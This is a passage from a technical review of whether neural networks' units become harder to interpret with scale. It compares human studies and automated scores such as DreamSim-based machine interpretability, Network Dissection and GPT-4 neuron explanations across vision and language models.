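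Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel respond that the weights of the largest vision model were not available and that, given the trends they saw, larger networks would be unlikely to change the results much. The argument from trends would be more convincing if they had tested one design at many sizes. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in almost every way, so an improvement from size could have offset a loss from design.

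They also acknowledge that they tested only individual units, on the assumption that each feature has its own unit. They think participants' better-than-chance performance shows that this approach is not entirely misguided, though it does not rule out features spread over many units. That is probably right, but participants can also do better than chance on a polysemantic unit if one of its features dominates the top images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, started from 80 of the same ResNet-50 units and found that people understood directions in activation space more easily than single neurons. Scale could have different effects on how well people understand neurons and directions.

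They respond to the suggestion that a better explanation method might reveal an improvement by saying that they used the two best and most common methods available. They also defend the two-choice task by arguing that it closely resembles how researchers study units in practice, but that argument has since been challenged.

### Choosing by elimination

Participants can sometimes find the right photograph without understanding the unit. In one trial from the 2023 study, the weakly activating reference images show that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to answer correctly, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

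Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%). Scores should have dropped to 50% if the task measured only people's understanding of the feature.

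The floor is therefore above chance, and it differs between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's floor and find that the order reverses, with ResNet-50 23 points above its floor and ViT-B/32 26.4 points above. This reversal depends on how the correction is made. If each gain is instead divided by the distance between the floor and a perfect score, the networks are nearly tied, since ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 possible points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%).

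Neither correction is clearly right, because people may rely less on elimination when the other references are informative. Differences in the floor are a more serious problem for the nine-network comparison. The two known floors differ by more than 6 points, twice the difference between the networks' raw scores, and the other seven networks have no measured floor. If elimination is easier in some networks than in others, raw scores near 80% could hide either an improvement with scale or a decline. This affects the experiments on harder images less, because they compare each network with itself.

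### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. A click scored 50 where activation was average and 100 at its peak. In the second task, they wrote a short description of the feature. The researchers measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were and used CLIP to estimate how well each description fitted the images.

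They applied these tasks to dictionary features from only the last layer of each of six vision transformers. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering between 545 and 1,305 features per network. They had found in a pilot that adding features improved the estimate for a network more than repeating trials did, so they tested far more units than the 2023 study and asked fewer people about each.

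| Network | What it learned from | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a comparison of size. ViT-B, whose layers are twice as wide, scored 5.7 points higher on pointing and slightly higher on agreement, while the descriptions for both networks got similar plausibility scores from CLIP. This is weak evidence that size helps, because it comes from one pair of fairly small networks and the dictionary for ViT-B was also twice as large. The researchers leave open what happens at larger sizes.

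Training made a bigger difference. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP are foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data and then used for many purposes. All four are about the same size as ViT-B but scored lower on both tasks, by 6 to 15 points in pointing. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. The test may instead have favoured networks trained to sort photographs into labelled classes, because the photographs came from ImageNet and the researchers chose the features that mattered most for assigning ImageNet labels. A foundation model's other features might do better on other images.

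The study also reports that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but it had little chance of finding a relationship with only six networks. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach significance, and the correlation between accuracy at segmentation (dividing an image into its parts) and the plausibility of descriptions was −0.77. All six correlations for classification and segmentation were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. Those for a third task, grouping the parts of an object, were close to zero. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a substantial trade-off.

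Networks whose features were active in smaller areas of the image were more readable, with correlations of 0.91 for pointing and 0.99 for plausibility. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing. The 2023 study tested a similar property in individual channels and found no reliable relationship between the local contrast of a unit's activation map and its score. The two results need not conflict, since one compares averages for whole networks and the other compares units within a network. But locality may not predict which units people will understand.

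Participants judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both pointing and agreement. Researchers who look through a network's features and find them clear may also be overestimating how well they understand them.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found large differences in interpretability between common pre-trained networks. Vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable. The result for transformers fits the 2023 scores, but the result for convolutional networks suggests that size or accuracy may help after all. The paper used computed measures of interpretability, which had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements in its user studies. Such measures can cover many more networks than experiments with people can,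 but they may also give high scores for properties that have little to do with human understanding.

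## Automated measurement across hundreds of vision networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether a unit's activations alone could predict how well people understand it, but found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how well people understand it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had more success by comparing the photographs. They replaced the participants in the two-choice task with a program that judges how alike two images look, and scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. This took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and they estimate that the same survey with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

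### The machine interpretability score

The program, DreamSim, uses several vision networks to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. It compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for photographs that look more alike. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's judgements of which images resemble each other.

The trials follow the human task, with 20 trials for each unit. E⁺ and E⁻ stand for the strongly and weakly activating reference photographs, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the two test photographs. The calculation for one trial has four steps:

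1. Average the similarity between a test photograph q and the nine photographs in a reference set E. Call the result s(q, E).
2. For the strongly activating test photograph, find how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones: Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻).
3. Do the same for the weakly activating test photograph: Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).
4. Turn the gap between the two into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋)/α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and α = 0.16.

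The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of p over the 20 trials.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.20 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ = 0.30. For q⁻ the averages are 0.22 and 0.32, so Δ₋ = −0.10. The difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋ is 0.40. Dividing this by 0.16 gives 2.5, and σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92.

The published formula multiplies the gap by α instead of dividing by it, which must be a mistake. Each Δ lies between −2 and 2, so the gap is at most 4, and σ(0.16 × 4) is only about 0.65. Zimmermann and colleagues report groups of units that average 0.99, which is possible only if the formula divides by α. They used 5% of the units from the 2023 study to choose a value of α that would make the scores cover roughly the same range as human scores. Nothing else in the formula depends on human answers about units, so there is little risk that they fitted it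 too closely to that dataset.

The formula also rewards choosing by elimination. In the example, the strong references contribute 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28 to the gap and the weak ones contribute 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. Even if the strong references carried no information, the weak ones would give a score of σ(0.12/0.16) ≈ 0.68. The automated version therefore has the same problem that Colin and colleagues found in the human task.

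### How well the score predicts people's answers

Across the networks in the 2023 study, the average machine score and the average human score have a correlation of 0.98. This correlation is based on 14 points, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. People scored close to 0.80 on every network in the standard task, but the plotted scores range from about 0.6 to 0.9, so much of the agreement probably comes from the difference between hard and easy settings. LPIPS and DISTS, two older similarity programs, perform about as well on this test, even though they are clearly worse at predicting scores for individual units. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the machine score can rank networks that people find almost equally readable.

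The results for individual units are more convincing, with a correlation of 0.80 between machine and human scores. Human scores based on about 30 answers are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of 1. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the limit at 0.82 by simulating 30 random answers for each unit. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they also sorted the units into 20 groups by machine score and found a correlation of 0.99 between the groups' average machine and human scores. Averaging removes the noise in people's answers, but it also hides the program's mistakes about particular units.

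They then used the machine scores to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. From each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The machine scores averaged 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and for the low group 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They tested these units on 236 new participants, who did best on the high group and worst on the low group, with the random units from 2023 in between. The human averages were close to the predicted ones, and the correlation between human and machine scores across the new units was 0.85.

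This is good evidence that the score can identify very easy and very hard units in ordinary convolutional networks, but weaker evidence that it can do so in the survey's many designs whose units no participant has seen.

### The 835 networks

Almost all the networks came from timm, a public library of vision models, and all were trained at least partly on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers of each network. The networks' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Of the nine networks that people had tested, CLIP ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-B scored lowest.

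More accurate networks tended to score lower. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average score is −0.50 in the paper's text (−0.55 for ranks) and −0.54 in its figure (−0.59 for ranks), so accuracy accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in scores among networks. A network's input resolution made no visible difference to its score.

The best units are about equally readable in nearly every network, with a 95th-percentile score close to 0.95. The networks differ mainly in their worst units. In those with the widest spread, the units fall into two groups, one much like the units of any other network and one scoring slightly above 0.5. The low-scoring group can greatly reduce a network's average. If readable units average 0.90 and unreadable ones 0.55, a network with a quarter of its units in the low-scoring group averages 0.81, near the bottom of the survey, although its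 other units are as clear as GoogLeNet's.

The four networks with the widest spread are three sizes of ResMLP and GMixer-24. All four use plain linear layers where other networks use convolution or attention. The cluster of near-unreadable units is therefore clearest in one family of designs, not in large or accurate networks generally.

Zimmermann and colleagues also list the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and score. These are some of them:

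| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average machine score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet but scores only 0.007 lower. At least up to that level of accuracy, a network can become much more accurate without its units becoming noticeably harder to understand by this measure. The score drops faster among the most accurate networks. But EVA-02 and CAFormer, unlike the two ResNets, were also trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet, so the networks in the table differ in more than accuracy.

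### Wider and later layers

Wider layers scored higher than narrower ones in the same network. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted layers into five groups by relative width. The correlation between a group's width and its average score was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, and 0.41 for batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations they receive. They see this as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make a network more interpretable, which is what the superposition hypothesis predicts.

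Correlations between five averages make the relation look much tighter than it is. Without grouping, the correlations are 0.26 and 0.06, so relative width accounts for about 7% of the variation among convolutional and linear layers. Some of that may be due to depth, because later layers in convolutional networks are usually wider. These correlations also compare layers within the same network, not whole networks of different widths. In a direct comparison of whole networks in the survey, the wider WideResNet-50 ranks below ResNet-50, the opposite of the trend across layers.

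A layer's depth, meaning its position in the network, has a stronger effect but not a steady one. Scores start high, dip in the first fifth of the network, climb through most of the rest and drop again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score is 0.85 when layers are sorted into 30 groups by depth. Without grouping it is 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in scores. In the 2023 study, people found later layers clearly easier to understand only in the two CLIP networks, but the study tested 84 units per network and could easily have missed a trend this weak. None of this implies that networks with more layers are more readable.

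Scores also differed slightly between layer types. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolution, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. This preserves the ranking of photographs by how strongly they activate the channel, or reverses it if the first constant is negative. The score is the same either way, because the formula treats the two ends of the ranking alike. A batch-normalisation layer that directly follows a convolution should therefore score the same as the convolution. The difference between the two types' averages must arise because they occur in different networks or at different places in them.

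### One network during training

Zimmermann and colleagues kept design, size and data constant by following a single network through training. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through ImageNet) and scored it after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, and photographs that share a dominant colour look alike. After one epoch the score jumped to about 0.93, higher than the average of any finished network in the survey. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. Later layers produced most of the initial jump, and the early layers did not improve.

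They tentatively suggest that a network first learns simple, weakly useful detectors, such as one for the color blue, since blue in a photograph makes a fish more likely. It later replaces these with complex detectors that are harder to work out. For some units whose scores had dropped sharply, the top photographs showed an obvious visual pattern after the first epoch and a less clear one at the end.

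Compared with the survey, this experiment is better evidence that learning to classify more accurately can lower the score, because so little else changes, but it is still one run of one design. It also shows that a network can score high without being useful, since the score peaked when the network had barely started to learn.

### Counting concepts instead

An older measure gives a different ranking. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units with a fixed list of about 1,200 concepts, covering objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The researchers combined several image collections in which people had marked where each concept appears, usually pixel by pixel, and called the result Broden.

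For each unit, they highlighted the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active. They compared this highlighted region with each labelled concept by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together. If the highlighted region covers 1,000 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 2,000, and they overlap on 200, the ratio is 200/2,800 ≈ 0.07. They counted a unit as a detector if its highest ratio for any concept was above 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

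By this measure ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet, the top network in the 2024 survey, came third. The relationship with accuracy was also the reverse of the survey's. When Bau and colleagues reused the networks' features to recognise human actions in photographs, networks with more object detectors tended to do better. An extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that interpretability is relevant to how well a representation generalises.

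One reason for the disagreement is that Network Dissection counts concepts while the machine score averages over units. A layer with more units has more chances to cover a concept, so it can have the highest count even if most of its units are uninterpretable. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152, the ResNet version Bau and colleagues tested. When they widened that layer of AlexNet to 768 units and replaced the layers after it, they found many more detectors at almost the same accuracy. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Width cannot explain the whole ranking, though, because VGG ranks above GoogLeNet with half as many units (512 versus 1,024).

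They also ranked the networks by the last convolutional layer alone, where object detectors are most common, whereas the 2024 survey averages over nearly all layers. A network's last layer could be very easy to interpret even if many units in earlier layers are unreadable.

The measures also miss different kinds of interpretable units. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden isn't counted as interpretable, even if what it detects is obvious to a person. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the automatic labels of AlexNet units that other raters had found interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden had too few labels for simple patterns. The machine score doesn't use labels, but it depends on the photographs looking alike. A unit that detects lamps of every shape could score high on Broden and low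 with DreamSim.

The older study supports the newer one on depth. Raters could interpret 59% of the units in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, 49% in the second, and 64%, 67% and 76% in the next three. These figures show the same early dip and later climb, and they come from human judgement rather than from either automated measure.

The two studies' findings on training are harder to reconcile. In an AlexNet learning to recognise scenes, Bau and colleagues saw detectors for objects and parts begin to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 images, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. They found no sign that units in the last convolutional layer became texture detectors first and object detectors later. If ResNet-50 develops similarly, its machine score peaks just as nameable detectors start to form, and Zimmermann and colleagues' account of simple detectors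 giving way to complex ones is at best incomplete. The networks and datasets differ, so this comparison casts doubt on that account but doesn't refute it.

### Does higher accuracy make units harder to read?

The survey's correlation does not show that accuracy itself lowers readability. More accurate networks also tend to have newer designs, different layer types, longer training and more data, and any of these could affect the score. Many of the 835 networks are also closely related, so the survey provides far fewer than 835 independent comparisons.

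Bau and colleagues showed that a network's units can become less readable without any change in its accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the activations of an AlexNet layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation in the next step gives identical answers. Adding batch normalisation, a real design change, also reduced the number of detectors significantly, though by less, while raising accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. This is possibly because batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the activations. A survey of networks with and without batch normalisation could therefore show accuracy rising as readability falls, although neither caused the other.

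The survey's data would make it possible to better separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. The timm library contains more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 that differ in training but not in size. If accuracy itself matters, the more accurate versions should have lower scores.

Accuracy is also a poor stand-in for size, and the survey reports no correlation between the score and the number of parameters. Experiments with pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, come closer to isolating size. von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet in several ways and to different degrees, usually retraining it afterwards. One version with 80% of its weights removed was slightly more accurate than the original. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the machine score was 0.09,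 which is not significant. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, used Network Dissection and similarly found that removing weights from ResNet-50 did not make it less interpretable until accuracy began to fall.

By both measures, therefore, spare parameters make little difference to how interpretable units are, even though the measures give different results when comparing architectures. But most of these pruning methods remove connections without changing the number of units, so they do not test the effect of width. Removing weights from a trained network also does not reproduce what happens when a larger network is trained from scratch.

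Accurate networks may also have units that people understand but DreamSim scores too low. For example, a unit might respond to musical instruments. Its strong references show a violin, a drum and a trumpet, and the strongly activating test photograph shows a piano. A person would see the connection at once, but the photographs don't look much alike. If the piano has an average similarity of 0.30 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, and the other test photograph has 0.24 and 0.27, the gap is 0.08 and the score for the trial is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, far lower than the score for a unit that simply detects blue would be.

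von Rad and Seuffert found something like this in the final layer of their networks, which has one unit for each ImageNet class. The top photographs for such a unit should nearly all show the class, so its meaning should be plain. The scores in this layer were nevertheless consistently low, and in three pruned networks they had no significant relation to how accurately the network recognised each class. Meanwhile, networks that were right only 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, could still score highly. The low scores may have a second cause, however. The final layer's outputs are probabilities, and thousands of photographs give almost exactly zero for any one class, so the weak references may be an arbitrary mixture.

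How much this bias affects the survey is uncertain. It cannot be very large in the nine networks of the 2023 study, because the machine score predicted people's answers almost as well as possible given the noise. It could be larger in the most accurate networks if they have more units for categories whose members look different from one another. Such units would score lower without being harder for people to understand. The 236 participants who tested the score's predictions saw only units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Repeating their experiment with low-scoring units from networks such as CAFormer-B36 would show whether people find those units as hard to understand as the score predicts.

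## Neurons in language models of different sizes and depths

The best-known evidence that neurons become harder to explain as language models grow comes from experiments OpenAI published in May 2023. In these experiments, GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### How the simulation score works

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, which has four steps for each neuron:

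1. Run the subject model on 50,000 text excerpts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show excerpts from this group to the explainer model, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the description and some other excerpts to a simulator, a language model that predicts the neuron's activation on each token without seeing the real values.
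4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the explanation score.

Suppose a neuron has the activations in the first row of this table, on a scale from 0 to 10. The rows below show the simulator's predictions from two different descriptions.

| | She | left | on | Monday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
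| Predicted from "days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

With *a* for the real activations, *p* for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − ā)(*p* − p̄) / √(Σ(*a* − ā)² × Σ(*p* − p̄)²)

The first description scores 50/√(48 × 80) ≈ 0.81, even though it misses "morning" altogether. The second scores 62/√(48 × 84.8) ≈ 0.97. Doubling every prediction would change neither score, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes of its predictions right.

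The calculation pools all the tokens from ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Random excerpts alone would often contain almost no activity, because most neurons fire rarely, and strongly activating excerpts alone would do little to penalise a description that is too broad.

The researchers also tested whether the description captures what the neuron does for the rest of the model, which a correlation does not show. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. If the average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.04, the score is 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they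 found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people prefer descriptions with higher scores.

### Low scores in GPT-2 XL, and lower ones in larger models

The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI found that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers.

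*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions for 400 of the neurons with a rule that ignores the descriptions. The rule predicts 1 for every token in the five strongly activating excerpts and 0 for every token in the random ones. It averaged 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4, and did better on 287 of the 400 neurons. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which was not told which excerpts were which. But a good description should let a simulator work out much of that and also identify the right tokens within each excerpt, which the typical description did not do.

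Scores fell further when OpenAI's researchers applied the method to larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet". OpenAI also found that training the subject model with different activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to the weighted sums of their inputs) raised scores. A model's design can therefore make its neurons easier or harder to describe, whatever its size.

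### Directions that are easier to describe

The researchers also looked for units that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 describe it, and simulated its activations from the description. They then adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched the simulated ones more closely, and repeated the process with a new description. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. An average direction scored better than about 98.5% of the neurons.

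This suggests that the choice of unit explains part of the low scores, since the layer held information that people could describe but that its neurons did not separate. But the size of the gap is misleading, because the search optimised the same score that the researchers reported, while GPT-2 was not trained to make its neurons easy to describe. A layer with thousands of neurons also has so many possible directions that a search can find some that fit simple descriptions, even if they cover little of what the layer does.

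The search also covered only one layer of one model. Repeating it in models of several sizes would help explain the fall in scores. If the best directions scored equally well in small and large models, the larger models' neurons would be mixing things that people can still describe.

### Errors in the best descriptions

Even a description that scores above 0.8 can be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, for about 0.6% of all neurons, and drew 300 of them at random. For each one, they wrote sentences containing things that the description covers and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the description covered it.

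The neurons fired on 64% of the things that matched their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the things that made the neurons fire (recall). One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Scores can be high despite such errors because the ten scoring excerpts rarely include a near miss, meaning text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. This flaw could matter more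 in larger models. If their neurons respond to finer distinctions, near misses will be rarer in random text, and descriptions that are too broad will more often score well.

The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict standard. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from each neuron's strongest examples, and many neurons also respond weakly to other things, so weak activity probably accounts for some of the low recall. It cannot explain the low precision, because a neuron that doesn't activate at all on a word its description covers, such as "Thursday", fails under even the most lenient threshold.

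Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions imply. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the value it takes for another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. Across such tests they found little or no effect. A single neuron may be too small a unit to have such an effect. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons together were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. In a task about state capitals, they also found small sets of neurons that represented a single step, such as getting from a city to its state. However, they chose these neurons by their effect on the output, not by their descriptions.

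### What human raters found

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports an Anthropic experiment, done a year before OpenAI's, in which people judged neurons in language models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). For each neuron, one of the authors looked at about 20 text snippets in which it fired strongly, with the activations highlighted. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. At each of five model sizes, the raters judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a modified one, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

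In the ordinary models, about 35% of neurons were interpretable, and this share did not change noticeably with size (it was 33% in the largest). This is the best human evidence on scale in language models. But each share is based on only 60 neurons and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall from 40% to 30% between the smallest and largest models could easily have gone unnoticed.

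The modified models used a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), designed to make neurons easier to understand. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction. The fractions add up to 1, and the strongest inputs get nearly all of that total. Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four inputs of 1 each become ¼. A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks, which favors representing each feature with its own neuron.

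SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but the share was only 42% at 64 layers. The drop is probably not just noise, since 42% is about two and a half standard errors below the combined result for the four smaller sizes. A method that makes neurons interpretable in small models may therefore stop working in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues did not know why this happened. The neurons of the 64-layer model seemed to them to represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater might need more than two minutes to recognise. They also considered that something about very deep models, or how they train, might weaken SoLU's effect. More sophisticated neurons should also have lowered the share in the ordinary 64-layer model, but that share did not change. The first explanation could still be right if the ordinary models' readable neurons were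 mostly simple ones at every size.

SoLU may also have hidden some features while making others clearer. Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the performance, but that step also amplifies faint patterns, so features that SoLU suppressed could still reach the next layer through activations too small for raters to notice. A 16-layer model with the extra step but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

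The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure. They no longer expected neurons with clear top examples to be equally clear at weaker activations, at least in models designed to have clear top examples. One rater, who was less willing to ignore small activations, passed only about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons, while the other two passed about 40%.

The raters' flat result and OpenAI's falling scores are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A rater could accept a neuron that fires strongly on legal phrases and weakly on much else, whatever the size of the model. To score well with OpenAI's method, a description must also predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, including tokens in random text. If neurons in larger models had equally clear patterns in their strong activity but messier weak activity, raters would accept the same share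 of neurons while explanation scores fell. This remains a guess, because nobody has run both tests on the same set of models.

### A better explainer and a larger model

Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For each, they generated 25 descriptions with an explainer they had trained for the task and kept the one that scored best. This cost less than five cents per neuron.

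The scores were much higher in Llama than in GPT-2 XL. The most common scores were around 0.5 or above in Llama, but close to 0 in most of GPT-2 XL's layers. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, while those by a human expert, who could revise each description after seeing its score, averaged 0.55.

These results do not show that a larger model has clearer neurons, because nearly everything else changed too. Much of the increase came from a new simulator, which Choi and colleagues trained on examples of descriptions and real activations. When they used an ordinary language model as the simulator, the averages for the same 100 neurons fell to 0.38 and 0.34. They warn that the trained simulator may have learned links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people. They also scored each description on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random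 ones, instead of five of each.

Comparing layers of the same model is more informative. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, then rose through the rest of the 32 layers. Scores from two other explainers followed the same pattern. This pattern resembles the early fall and later rise in image networks more than the decline in GPT-2 XL.

Other language models do show a decline in later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a method that summarises each neuron in a SoLU model as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs predicted neuron activity well in early layers and gradually less well in later ones. In BERT, an older language model, descriptions of learned directions also scored worse in later layers. No rule about depth fits all of these models, and the direction of the trend may depend on the architecture, the training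 text or the scoring method.

In several of Llama's layers, the scores formed a low group and a high group. If these groups change differently as models get larger, an average score would not show it.

### Neurons that recur in different models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) report that different groups of neurons follow different trends as models get larger. They ran pairs of similarly sized language models on the same 10 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. When two neurons were each other's closest match, the researchers counted them as shared and called them Rosetta Neurons. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

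Larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The models had between 40,000 and 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this 50-fold increase in total neurons gives about ten times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that is shared falls to about a fifth of what it was.

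The shared neurons also became more selective with size. Dravid and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's effect is on a few of the output tokens it promotes. This concentration rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the images that activate each neuron most and asked whether these had a single visual feature in common. The proportion of neurons for which GPT-5.4 found a common feature rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the others.

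One of the shared neurons in a 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used only its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. They found nearly all of them, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. Another neuron in the same model also fired on JavaScript but had no match in the other model, and its score was 0.09.

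They explain the pattern by each network's limited capacity for keeping features apart, which is proportional to its number of neurons. When features are ranked by how much they matter for predicting text, their importance falls as a power β of their rank. The network therefore does best by using extra neurons both to give more features a clean neuron and to make existing clean neurons cleaner. The number of clean neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 1/β. If β is 2, a network with four times as many neurons has only twice as many clean ones, so their share halves. This calculation assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, which is disputed.

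Dravid and colleagues also separated size from training time by comparing pairs of Pythia models at five sizes and several stages of training. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting point.

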